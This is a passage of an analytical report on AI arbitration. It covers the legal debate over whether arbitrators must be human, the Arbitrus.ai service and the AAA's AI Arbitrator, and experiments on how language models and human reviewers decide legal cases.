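The point about partiality is also weak. Later in the same article, Horton warns that AI could carry over the prejudices of its programmers or of the past decisions it learned from. A court could also easily call an arbitrator partial if one party had trained it. Broyde and Mei also assume that software cannot misbehave, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that using AI keeps the process sound because it is incapable of the misconduct listed in section 10.

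The dictionaries are Horton's best evidence. A critic could reply that they described arbitrators as people only because no other kind existed. A dictionary of the period would probably have defined a chauffeur as a person who drives a car, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a driverless car has a chauffeur. The present Supreme Court pays close attention to what words meant when Congress used them, so Horton's reading would have a serious chance there.

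### The argument from freedom of contract

Broyde and Mei start from the parties' agreement rather than the meaning of the word "arbitration". They see arbitration as a form of private self-government, in which naming AI as the arbitrator is one of the choices the parties may make.

Broyde and Mei rely on a line of Supreme Court cases. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Court described the Act's main purpose as enforcing arbitration agreements according to their terms, and upheld a clause that ruled out class actions. Earlier cases had struck down a California law that kept wage claims out of arbitration, and had allowed companies to arbitrate even antitrust claims, reasoning that a party who arbitrates gives up a courtroom but keeps its legal rights. Broyde and Mei infer that a court must enforce a clause naming AI as the arbitrator and that no state may forbid such a clause. Section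 5 of the Act also gives them some support, because it requires courts to follow any method the agreement provides for appointing the arbitrator.

All these cases, however, concerned arbitration by people. They require courts to enforce the terms of an arbitration agreement, but a court must first decide whether the process the parties agreed to is arbitration. As Horton notes, a federal appeals court held in 2008 that a process that does not count as arbitration "is not enforceable under the FAA", whatever the parties call it. Concepcion does not settle whether a decision by software counts as arbitration.

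Judge Posner's remark that parties can choose any arbitration procedure short of trial by battle or ordeal also makes an exception, "more doubtfully", for a panel of three monkeys. Advocates of AI arbitration like to quote this sentence, although it contains a doubt about arbitrators who are not human. The remark does not settle whether an arbitrator must be human, because Posner was joking and the case had nothing to do with who may be an arbitrator.

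Broyde and Mei list Horton among the critics of AI in arbitration, and they answer the critics mainly by asking why academics should deny parties a method that the parties trust. As a policy argument, that reply is strong when two businesses have bargained over the arbitration clause, but weaker when a company has imposed the clause on its customers. It also doesn't help a judge decide what Congress meant by a word in a statute.

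The choice between the two readings would have large practical effects:

| | If the FAA covers only decisions by a person | If the FAA covers AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Must a court enforce a clause that names AI as sole arbitrator? | Only if state law provides for it | Yes, unless an ordinary contract defence applies |
| Can a state ban AI arbitrators? | Yes | Probably not |
| Can a state permit them with safeguards? | Yes | It could add few safeguards that apply only to arbitration |

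States have begun to act before the question is settled. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Horton told Bloomberg Government that a state that banned all use of AI in arbitration would risk a conflict with federal law. He could more easily imagine a state prohibiting full automation or attaching conditions to it.

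The roofer and the owner could try to avoid the question of whether an arbitrator must be human by promising in a contract to pay whatever sum a program calculates. Companies often agree to accept an outsider's figure, such as an accountant's valuation of shares, and courts can enforce that promise as an ordinary contract. But if the owner refused to pay, the roofer would have to sue for breach of contract and could not use the FAA's quick procedure for confirming an award. A company whose opponent kept its money abroad would also be unable to use the New York Convention to collect. For a $20,000 claim, an ordinary lawsuit could easily cost more than the software had saved.

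### Signatures, and countries that require a human

Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Act basically requires courts to enforce agreements according to their terms, and asked whether that should include an agreement to use AI. But she considers enforcement questionable "if it's pure AI" and no human signs off on the award.

An arbitration company can easily supply a human signature. Fortuna Arbitration's rules have a human agent sign each award on behalf of Arbitrus.ai. The company must have a person review certain rulings that end a case early, such as a dismissal, but for other rulings it only reserves the right to have staff check the software's work. The signature meets Schmitz's concern if the agent reads the file and is free to reject the result, but probably not if the agent signs 50 awards in a morning. A court can't tell from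 the signature which of these happened.

Some legal systems more clearly require a human arbitrator, and Horton gives three examples. Scotland's Arbitration Act of 2010 provides that "only an individual may act as an arbitrator". France adopted a rule in 2011 that requires a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company. In England, a High Court judgment of 2015 stated that only a natural person can be an arbitrator. The drafters of such rules probably meant to exclude companies, but the wording excludes software just as clearly.

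Where the requirement is mandatory, the second premise fails for AI that decides alone. Two Scottish companies cannot contract out of such a rule in an arbitration seated in Edinburgh, though they could choose a seat elsewhere. The French rule does not directly bind an international case in Paris, because it is in the part of the code on domestic arbitration. But even after changing the seat, the winner may need to collect in a third country, and the New York Convention lets courts there refuse an award that conflicts with their own public policy. A German supplier with an AI award against a Brazilian customer would have to persuade a Brazilian judge, who has probably never seen such an award, to enforce it. The supplier would avoid most of that risk by using a human arbitrator with the same software.

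### Arbitrus.ai

Arbitrus.ai is the most direct attempt to sell what Broyde and Mei defend. Its founders were Kimo Gandall, then a student at Harvard Law School; Kenny McLaren, a computer scientist; and Brian Potts, a partner at the law firm Husch Blackwell. They planned to launch it on 3 February 2025, according to LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025). Gandall and McLaren had described the system in a paper with Jack Kieffaber, a recent Harvard law graduate who had earlier written about an imaginary "Judge.ai".

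The software first uses a group of statistical models to predict the basic outcome of a case. A language model then writes the legal analysis, and another program checks the result. The founders planned to have people review the output during the early period.

The process resembles a very short documents-only arbitration. The respondent has seven days to answer, and the claimant has seven to reply. The software can allow another seven days for more evidence, then hold a written hearing within a further seven. It has three days to rule. These steps take up to 31 days, and the award can take another 30. The maximum of 61 days is less than half the 135 days of the AAA's fast track. LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge* (2025) reported the company's promise of decisions within 72 hours, which evidently covers only the ruling.

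The loser can appeal to a company committee, which may pass the appeal to a human arbitrator. One ground for appeal is that the software broke the company's rules. Another is that it invented a case or a fact, but the loser normally has to show that the invention could have changed the result. The second ground does not cover claims that the software misread a real case or gave a real fact too little weight. If Arbitrus.ai misunderstood the surveyor's report in the roof dispute, the owner would have to accept the decision.

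Gandall and colleagues claimed that the product cut the price of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to "a flat $10k", that it "performs just as well as human arbitrators right now", and that it would lead to an "Arbitration State".

The price was not flat. These are the totals for commercial claims of different sizes under the fee schedule that LawNext published:

| Amount claimed | Arbitrus.ai's filing and closing fees |
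|---|---|
| $20,000 | $5,000 |
| $100,000 | $10,000 |
| $400,000 | $15,000 |
| $2 million | $30,000 |

The roofer and the owner would have paid $5,000 between them, compared with the AAA arbitrator's flat fee of $1,750 plus filing fees. For a small documents-only case, the AI may well have been more expensive. Gandall and colleagues' own example of a claim under $75,000 assumes a human arbitrator who works 21 hours at $500 an hour, or $10,500. Arbitrus.ai would save about half of that, far less than the 90% in the headline. The saving looks more credible for large claims. For a $2 million claim, its $30,000 fee is less than a quarter of the AAA's $139,080 median for tribunals in large international cases, though the parties would still have their own costs.

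The evidence for equal performance is weaker still. The makers tested the system on 100 invented disputes, generated with AI from real cases reported online, and graded the opinions themselves. They found no made-up content, no unanswered issues and two legal points without a proper source. These are good results, but a system that made up content in 3% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 100 cases.

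More importantly, no human arbitrators decided the same disputes. In a footnote, Gandall and colleagues leave the comparison with humans to future studies and admit that AI-written cases may overemphasise certain kinds of facts. An arbitrator can write a complete opinion with genuine citations and still award the money to the wrong party. The test is therefore some evidence that the system wrote competent opinions in early 2025, but almost no evidence that it decided disputes as well as a person.

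The "Arbitration State" is a forecast. Gandall and colleagues expect people to do more of their business and talking on private platforms, whose owners can require arbitration. They also expect automated arbitration to be cheap enough to gradually draw most disputes away from the public courts. The paper offers little evidence that anyone was switching to it, and the forecast depends on a generous reading of the FAA. If Horton is right about the word "person", no federal law obliges a court to enforce the private system's decisions. Courts would still be needed anyway, because a winner who does not get paid needs a judge to order the seizure of a bank account.

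There is little public evidence of what happened to Arbitrus.ai after its launch. An undated entry in Legaltech Hub, a directory of legal technology, describes the service as offering a binding decision in as little as seven days, but the entry is not evidence that anyone used the service or that it is still running. A year after the launch, the lawyers and scholars who spoke to Bloomberg Government still considered it an open question whether awards made by AI alone are enforceable.

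An AI product named as arbitrator in a long-term contract may be discontinued before a dispute arises. Section 5 of the FAA lets a court replace an arbitrator who cannot serve, but a judge might find that the parties agreed to arbitrate only with that software. Courts faced a similar problem after 2009, when the National Arbitration Forum, which had handled 214,000 debt collection cases in 2006, agreed to stop taking them. Many contracts still named it, and judges disagreed about whether to appoint a replacement or send the parties to court.

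## How the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator works

The AAA took a more cautious route than the makers of Arbitrus.ai. Despite the product's name, a human arbitrator reviews and signs every award that the AI Arbitrator drafts, so the AAA does not need a court to accept software as an arbitrator. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published shortly before the launch in November 2025, the association stressed that every award "remains the human arbitrator's award, not the AI's". Its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) give the software a larger role than that statement implies, because both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, which the human then reviews, revises as needed and finalises.

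### From filing to award

To use the system, the roofer files on the AAA's online platform, with a short account of the dispute, the amount claimed and a copy of the arbitration clause. He also agrees to the AAA's rules for AI-led cases and pays a $2,500 fee. The warehouse owner then has ten business days to agree. If he refuses, the AAA refunds the fee and moves the case to its ordinary process. If the contract never mentioned the AAA, the owner must sign an agreement to arbitrate before the roofer can file.

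Once the owner has agreed, the roofer uploads his statement, evidence and any legal authorities. The owner answers and the roofer replies. If the owner also wants money for stock ruined by the leak, he must file a counterclaim, which costs him another $2,500 and lets him file a last reply. There is no hearing. Neither the software nor the human arbitrator will consider anything outside these submissions, such as a photograph the roofer forgot to upload.

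The software summarises the claims, exhibits and law in each submission, and the parties can correct the summaries. It then writes a second set of summaries of the whole case, covering each side's position, the key issues and a timeline. According to the American Arbitration Association's current product page, *AI Arbitrator*, both sides can also comment on the second set, and their comments go to the human arbitrator. The owner might object, for example, that the timeline puts the first leak after the air-conditioning work, although his surveyor dated the water stains to the month before.

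After that, the parties see nothing until they receive the award. The software summarises the key issues for the human arbitrator, who can edit them, and then analyses each one. The arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis before the software drafts the award. According to the law firm Dechert, the arbitrator reads the case summary and the parties' comments before directing the software to generate the analysis and the draft.

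The draft gives brief reasons and can propose damages, lawyers' fees and a division of the costs. In the roof dispute, it might attribute two badly sealed seams to the roofer and one puncture to the other crew, take $6,000 off the price and propose awarding the roofer $14,000. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, including the amount, before signing it. Either side then has ten business days to ask for a clerical or arithmetical error to be corrected, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision itself.

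### What the human arbitrator sees and controls

The software also picks the human arbitrator. The parties get one name from the AAA's national roster, after a check for conflicts of interest, whereas the fast track gives them five names to strike and rank. If a party objects on grounds such as bias or a lack of diligence, the AAA removes the arbitrator and the software chooses another. The arbitrators receive training in reviewing AI-generated analyses, and the AAA's product page lists 17 of them.

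The arbitrator formally has complete power over the draft but little time to use it, because the award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. The rules require diligence and good faith but don't say how much of the original file the arbitrator must read. An arbitrator who relied on the summaries and the draft would see only the software's account of the roof dispute. If the software misread the date on a photograph, the arbitrator would learn of the error only by opening the photograph or because a party complained.

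That makes the parties' check valuable, since nobody knows the file better than they do. But it covers only the summaries. If the software summarizes the surveyor's report correctly but draws a poor conclusion from it, the parties have no chance to object, because the AAA does not show them the analysis of the issues or the draft award. Withholding these is defensible, since human arbitrators do not usually circulate their drafts either, and a party that had seen a draft in its favor would find it hard to accept losing.

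Because of this secrecy, the losing party cannot tell whether the human arbitrator changed anything. The parties also agree never to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff to testify about the case, and the AAA decides which of its documents are too confidential to release. A losing party who suspected a hasty review would therefore struggle to find out how long the arbitrator had spent on the case. Later sections discuss experiments on how often human reviewers catch an AI's errors.

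### How the AAA built it

The AAA developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. It runs on OpenAI's models, as The Verge reported in *All rise for JudgeGPT*. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), it also uses more than 1,500 past construction awards, expert-labelled examples, and a "structured legal prompt library", meaning a collection of written instructions for the model. Construction lawyers and members of the AAA's construction panel tested each phase and gave feedback.

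The AI arbitrator uses several components in turn. *Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026), a set of slides for a meeting in New York, describes "task-specific agents" that operate across the process. Diana Didia, the AAA's chief technology officer, assigns interpretation, reasoning and drafting to language models, and leaves steps with a fixed answer to ordinary rule-based software. McKinsey adds that the tool breaks each claim down into its component arguments. This division lets people check each stage, but it also means an early mistake can spread. If the summary of the surveyor's report omits the date of the stains, a later component that works from the summary can't take that date into account.

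In its launch announcements, the AAA describes the system as "trained" on the awards but does not explain what that means. The developers may have used the awards to adjust the model's internal parameters or to write and test the instructions. A lawyer could read and dispute the instructions, but not the parameters.

The AAA says it used the actual reasoning of its arbitrators, so the awards it chose must have contained reasons, which standard fast-track awards need not include. The collection therefore probably leans towards bigger and more heavily argued cases than a $20,000 dispute. Each award also records only what one arbitrator concluded, which may have been wrong.

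Before the launch, the AAA evaluated the system against completed cases. Didia describes the benchmark as "human parity" rather than "theoretical perfection". That is a fair standard for a tool meant to do what arbitrators do, but it does not specify what the AAA measured. Agreement with the original arbitrator would be one measure, but a weak one if two competent arbitrators would often have disagreed about the same file. Didia's slides omit the number of test cases, the rate of agreement, and whether the test cases were separate from the 1,500 awards. The AAA's product page has no test results, and there appears to be no published evaluation by anyone outside the association.

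### Why it began with small construction cases

The AAA opened the system on 3 November 2025 to construction disputes between two parties who agreed to a decision based on documents. Construction produces many disputes, and the AAA, unlike most of its competitors, had many past awards to build on. The AAA's advice from the project, given in its *MAICON 2025 Highlights*, is to "start where data is strong".

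Some cases that turn on testimony or credibility can still get past the documents-only restriction, although the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) wrote that the restriction eliminates them. The roofer's foreman and the air-conditioning installer could each sign a statement blaming the other's crew for the hole. Somebody would still have to decide whom to believe, with less information than at a hearing. The restriction works best when the documents settle the dispute, as when a contract fixes the price of extra work and the only question is whether the owner ordered it in writing.

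Limiting a case to two parties excludes the chains of owners, contractors, subcontractors and insurers that complicate building disputes. The limit would be awkward even in the roof dispute, because the installer is not a party and the award could not order him to pay for the puncture he made. If the owner wanted all three of them in one case, the AAA could take it off the platform. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) defers multi-party and cross-border disputes to later phases.

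Both sides must opt in, so a loser has less reason to complain about having used the system. But this also means the early users will be unusual. Two businesses that trust each other enough to agree on an experimental procedure while in a dispute over money may well have had an easy dispute to begin with. Good results from such cases would be less impressive than the same results from a random sample.

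The AAA also meant the first cases to be small. *International Arbitration*, a February 2026 note from the law firm Akin, says the option is open only to low-value claims without complex questions of fact or law. The rules set no dollar limit, but they let the AAA remove any case it considers unsuitable.

### Time and fees

The AAA told Bloomberg Government that the system can cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, a reduction of 40–50%. On its own product page it claims only 20–25%, which would bring the same cases down to somewhere between 45 and 60 days. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and the deadlines in the AAA's rules fit the modest one better:

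| Step, if there is no counterclaim | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Owner agrees and may respond briefly | 10 business days |
| Roofer's submission | 10 business days |
| Owner's submission | 10 business days |
| Roofer's reply | 10 business days |
| Parties comment on the summaries | No fixed period in the rules |
| Human arbitrator issues the award | 5 business days |
| Total | 45 business days, plus the time for comments |

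Forty-five business days is nine weeks, or 63 calendar days. Parties who used every deadline in full would take about as long as the AAA says a case took before, and longer if they asked for the five-day extension allowed to each side at each submission. They would have to file early to finish in 30 days.

Much of the schedule's speed has little to do with AI. The human arbitrator has a week to issue the award, compared with 14 days in the AAA's fast track, so faster drafting saves about a week. The AAA saves the rest by dropping the first meeting with the arbitrator and the exchange of names, and by giving the parties short deadlines. An institution could make those changes with a human arbitrator who writes the whole award, much as the ICC does in its expedited procedure.

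The $2,500 fee is simple and fairly low. It includes the arbitrator's pay, which was $1,750 by itself in the fast track. In an ordinary case, the administrative fees in the American Arbitration Association's *Construction Arbitration Fee Schedule* rise with the amount claimed, and the arbitrator's pay is extra. A flat fee should therefore save more on a $100,000 claim than on a $20,000 one. If there is a counterclaim, the two sides pay $5,000 in total, the same as Arbitrus.ai's fees for a claim the size of the roofer's.

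The AAA advertises cost savings of 35–45% without giving the size of claim or the costs it counted. If $2,500 were 35% less than the ordinary fees, those fees would be about $3,850. If the roofer and the owner also spent $9,500 on lawyers, a surveyor and an estimate, the $1,350 saving would be about 10% of the total bill. The saving could be larger if the simpler process also reduced their lawyers' hours.

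These percentages are also old. In October 2025, before the public launch, the AAA reported that cases in "early testing" ended 20–25% faster and were at least 35% cheaper. In December 2026, its product page gave nearly the same figures as "early results from the AI Arbitrator". If they still come from that testing, they do not reflect paying users' experience.

### How many people have used it

Very few parties had used the AI Arbitrator by the spring of 2026. The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*, from February, reported that the system had one case on its docket. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote that it had not issued an award as of March, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The AAA receives thousands of business cases a year, so one case in the first three months is a slow start even for a narrow product.

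Lawyers' caution explains some of this. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found that lawyers were enthusiastic about the possibilities but that many were reluctant to go first. A lawyer who recommends the AI Arbitrator over the ordinary process and loses has to explain the choice to the client. When a New York association of dispute-resolution professionals invited comments in ACR-GNY's *AI Arbitrator* (2025), one lawyer replied that he would not use it, while a former judge thought it would be a very valuable option.

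Other doubts concern the decision itself. In *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, Hahn Loeser pointed out that a single arbitrator on a fixed fee already handles most small construction claims, and asked whether parties would risk early AI errors for more speed. The firm also described the AI as the finder of fact and law, which the AAA would dispute. Quinn Emanuel reported a common view that weighing evidence and reaching a just outcome require human judgment. The AAA agrees that human judgment is essential and says the human arbitrator supplies it. How convincing that is depends on what the arbitrator does in those five business days, and the AAA has given no figures on how often arbitrators change the drafts.

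Frank Rossi, the AAA's chief operations and revenue officer, had reservations about the AI arbitrator at first. According to the AAA's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, strong interest from long-standing customers helped change his mind. However, showing interest in a demonstration takes little commitment, and those customers had not yet sent many disputes.

The AAA has nevertheless widened the system's scope. In September 2025 it promised to add industries and higher-value claims during 2026. In mid-July, the AAA's *AI Arbitration Explained* still described the tool as available only for construction cases and unsuitable for complex or large-dollar ones. By December the AAA was also accepting commercial cases, again only those with two parties and decided on documents alone. Commercial cases range from unpaid invoices to failed software projects, so experience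 with construction disputes may be of limited help.

The December product page lists the system's prizes but not the number of cases or arbitral awards, so readers can't tell from it whether the AAA expanded because the first cases went well or because there were too few of them. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke see the tool more as the next step in a gradual progression than as an experiment. The AAA's own essay of May 2026 called it an experiment, which seems the better word because the system has so little public record. The association's president, Bridget McCormack, who championed the project, was due to leave on 2 October 2026, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*.

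### The Resolution Simulator

The AAA announced the Resolution Simulator in March 2026. It generates a non-binding simulated decision from one party's submissions, without needing the other side's consent. The AAA suggests using it to plan a negotiation or to give a client a realistic idea of the case, according to LawNext's *American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator, Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool* (2026). The Simulator was apparently not yet in general use in July, when the AAA wrote that it would launch the tool that year.

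If the roofer used it, the forecast would rest on his version of events. He has not seen the surveyor's report, and he is unlikely to argue the owner's case as well as the owner would. The AI Arbitrator uses submissions from both sides, and a human is responsible for the result. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* warns against confusing the two products. Under the rules for AI-led cases, parties who want a non-binding opinion based on both sides' evidence can agree at the start that the human arbitrator's award will be advisory only.

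The Simulator may also help sell the AI Arbitrator. Quinn Emanuel wrote that the AAA hopes lawyers will become less sceptical if they can try the technology with little at stake before submitting a live dispute. This is a sensible way to address their reluctance to go first, but lawyers who use the Simulator learn only whether its reasoning sounds plausible and cannot tell whether a real arbitrator would have agreed.

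The Simulator raises the same problem as Fortuna Arbitration's private forecasts when the parties later use the AI Arbitrator. The same technology powers both products, and the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* page advertises the forecasts for use "before, during, or outside" a binding arbitration. A party could in effect test its case on the system that will draft the award. Didia notes that parties already use AI to simulate outcomes, and sees a risk of imbalance if only arbitrators face restrictions.

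## How well AI decides cases, and how well people check it

If the AAA published test results for its AI Arbitrator, they would mean little to readers who did not know what the association counts as a good decision. A tester could compare the software's awards with those of human arbitrators, or check whether the awards apply the law correctly, whether similar cases get similar results, or whether the losing party accepts the outcome. Software can do well on one of these standards and badly on another, even in a small dispute.

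### Four ways to mark an award

Suppose the roofing contract requires the roofer to report damage by other trades in writing within seven days, or pay for the repair himself. He finds the puncture, phones the owner the same afternoon, but doesn't write until the ninth day. The repair costs $6,000, and the owner has not yet paid the last $20,000 of the price. Courts in their state enforce such deadlines strictly, but seven out of ten experienced construction arbitrators would excuse the roofer because the owner knew about the puncture in time.

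The legally correct award is then $14,000, while most arbitrators would award $20,000. Software built on past awards could easily learn to award $20,000, so it would score high on agreement with human arbitrators and low on legal correctness. If it always awarded $20,000, it would also be perfectly consistent. Software that awarded $14,000 in one run and $20,000 in the next would be right half the time, but the size of the award would depend on chance.

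Parties may accept or fight an award for reasons other than its accuracy. The roofer might accept losing $6,000 if the award explained why his phone call did not count, but fight an award of the same amount that never mentioned the call. The owner might pay $6,000 too much because a lawyer would cost more. Gorer adds that parties may lose confidence in arbitration if they think AI does most of the deciding, even if the awards are good.

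Agreement with past awards is the easiest standard to measure, since institutions hold thousands of them, but the score should be compared with how often arbitrators agree with each other. If two arbitrators with the same file would reach the same result 80% of the time, software that matches one of them 80% of the time does as well as another arbitrator would. High agreement is also weak evidence that software applies the law correctly, because a program that predicts judges well will also predict their mistakes. Gandall and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI predicted US Supreme Court outcomes correctly 91% of the time, against as little as 75% for people.

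Legal correctness is harder to measure because someone has to decide what the right answer is. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on AI in judicial decisions and focuses on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Researchers can later check those predictions against what the defendant did, but no later event shows whether an award of damages was right.

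### The same case for models and judges

Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a case with a known answer. *Judge AI* (Eric Posner and Saran, 2026) reused an experiment that others had run on 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. Participants ruled on the appeal of a military leader whom a tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes. Some received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversal. The defendant either regretted the violence or ridiculed the tribunal, a difference meant to be legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, with summaries of the two longest documents because the full texts exceeded the model's limit.

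The gap was widest when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, as did 91% of the students but only about 40% of the judges. Overall, the defendant's character swayed the judges but had no significant effect on GPT-4o or the students. GPT-4o did not always follow precedent, though, and still upheld the conviction about three times in four when the precedent supported reversal.

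A war crimes appeal has little in common with a dispute over an unpaid invoice. *Silicon Formalism*, the follow-up by Posner and Saran (2026), used a more ordinary problem that 61 federal judges had already tackled. A driver injured his passenger, and a court valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law had no cap, so the judge had to choose between the two states' laws. In the versions set in Wyoming, a firm rule required the judge to apply the law of the place of the accident. In those set in South Dakota, a looser standard favored the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment's designers took to be the state where both people lived.

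The judges reached the designers' answer 52% of the time, about as often as a coin would. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs, 25 for each of eight versions of the case. Posner and Saran also tried seven other models:

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
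| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 was consistent but decided half the cases wrongly. It always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule, apparently because it applied the law of the parties' home state whatever the instructions required. This is why a tester should look at more than one standard.

The judges' 52% is less damning than it looks, partly because they had only 50 minutes and no clerks. They scored about 77% under the Wyoming rule, if the four versions count equally, and about 45% under the South Dakota standard. Posner and Saran doubt that all the South Dakota departures were errors, because the standard lists several factors and the shared home state is only "likely" to matter most. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap, which they applied in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%. The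 case papers described the passenger's injuries in gruesome detail, and some judges may have used the standard's flexibility to let her recover the full sum.

GPT-5 did not use that leeway in any of its 100 South Dakota runs. In a separate test, Posner and Saran told the model that it was in an experiment and should consider sympathy directly, and the results were the same. GPT-4o had been just as hard to steer in the war crimes case. When told that real judges take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's later work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant.

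This suggests that, in arbitration, a strong model would enforce the roofer's seven-day deadline as written. Two companies that negotiated every clause may want that. But many parties choose an arbitrator from the building trade because they want someone who knows when builders overlook a late letter, and a contract that calls for a "fair and reasonable" result requires the arbitrator to use discretion. These experiments give much better evidence that AI can apply a clear rule than that it can exercise discretion well.

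The 200 perfect runs are also narrower evidence of how well AI applies rules than they may seem. Posner and Saran acknowledge that running one model 200 times is more like asking one person the same question 200 times than asking 200 people. The runs covered eight versions of a single case, in which the papers were complete and an earlier judge had already decided the facts. In most building disputes the parties disagree about the facts, so somebody has to decide what happened before applying any rule.

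### Hard cases and better advocates

Models have been less consistent on questions where lawyers disagree. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 hard questions from real cases and put each one repeatedly to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5. The models sometimes changed which side they said should win when asked the same question again, even on the setting that should make their answers most repeatable. All three models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how often current models do this, but it shows that a tester who runs each case only once will miss the problem.

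A model that gives the same answer every time it reads the same submissions can still give a different one if a better lawyer writes them. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals that had divided the judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model set-ups acted as judge. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should have won half its cases if advocacy made no difference.

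Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the difference in wins between two advocates, divided by twice the number of cases. If one wins 75 of 100 cases and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the advocates did equally well, and 0.5 means one of them always won. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores implied that the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63% to over 90%.

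Some persuadability is desirable, because a judge should respond to good arguments. Human judges also respond to good advocates, and the experiment did not measure how much. A low score is not always a good sign, since a model that ignored the arguments and picked winners at random would also get one. Still, the result matters for a procedure that relies on written submissions. If the roofer writes his own submission and the owner's insurer pays for the best model available to write the other side's, the roofer may lose a close case for that reason alone.

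Specialist law can be harder still. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. On average the models got 72% of the facts right but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. The human examiners said one answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another model also graded the answers, and its marks differed substantially from the examiners', which is a good reason not to let AI grade AI answers.

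No published experiment appears to have compared the awards that AI and human arbitrators make on the same arbitration file. Broyde and Mei list this comparison as work still to do.

### Whether a reviewer catches the mistakes

Most institutions that use AI to draft decisions plan to have a person check the draft. Whether that check helps doesn't depend only on how good the software is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a tool that predicts better than judges may still not improve their decisions, because judges may ignore it when it is right. In bail and sentencing, where judges often override the software, they found that it had changed decisions modestly at most.

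The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Gorer fears that arbitrators will slip from reasoning about a case into "post-hoc validation" of what the software wrote.

The closest legal experiment comes from debt collection in Los Angeles, where the county's trial court receives as many as 30,000 requests a year for judgment against people who mostly never responded. Court lawyers spend about four minutes on each request. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, 10% should have ended in a smaller sum, and 32% needed corrections before judgment. These error rates make hurried human review an easy standard for software to beat.

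Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that indicates whether a case meets each legal requirement and shows the passage it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Students who had it were, on average, 26% faster per requirement and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They caught most of its mistakes, but they also made some errors by following it that unaided students avoided.

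Students were much more accurate with the assistant than without it, but about as accurate as the assistant alone. On whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time, unaided students were right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87%, and students with the assistant 88%. On whether the creditor was asking for more than its original complaint had claimed, the assistant alone scored 93% and students with the assistant 91%. The assistant's answers were also easier to check than a draft decision on who caused a leak, because each question had an answer somewhere in the file and the assistant highlighted the line, whereas an arbitrator reviewing the leak decision would have no single line to look up.

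*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. The judges were randomly assigned to receive an AI assistant with training in its use, the assistant with only a general technology course, or the course alone. Districts with a typical share of judges in the first group resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The judges mainly used the assistant for legal research and help with writing, so the experiment did not test whether they would catch a wrong decision in a finished draft. The fall in appeals suggests that quality did not drop, but litigants who have run out of money may not appeal a bad judgment.

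Medicine offers a more exact way to measure automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate alone and again with AI advice. The study measured the share of all AI-assisted assessments in which a pathologist who had been right alone became wrong after receiving wrong advice. When the AI is usually right, this share can be small even if pathologists often give way to its errors. If the AI gives wrong advice in 10 cases out of 100 and the pathologist abandons a correct answer in four of them, the measure is only 4%, although the pathologist gave way to 40% of the wrong advice.

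### What review does to the error rate

Three numbers determine how many wrong awards remain after a review. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct drafts that the reviewer spoils. Then:

final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

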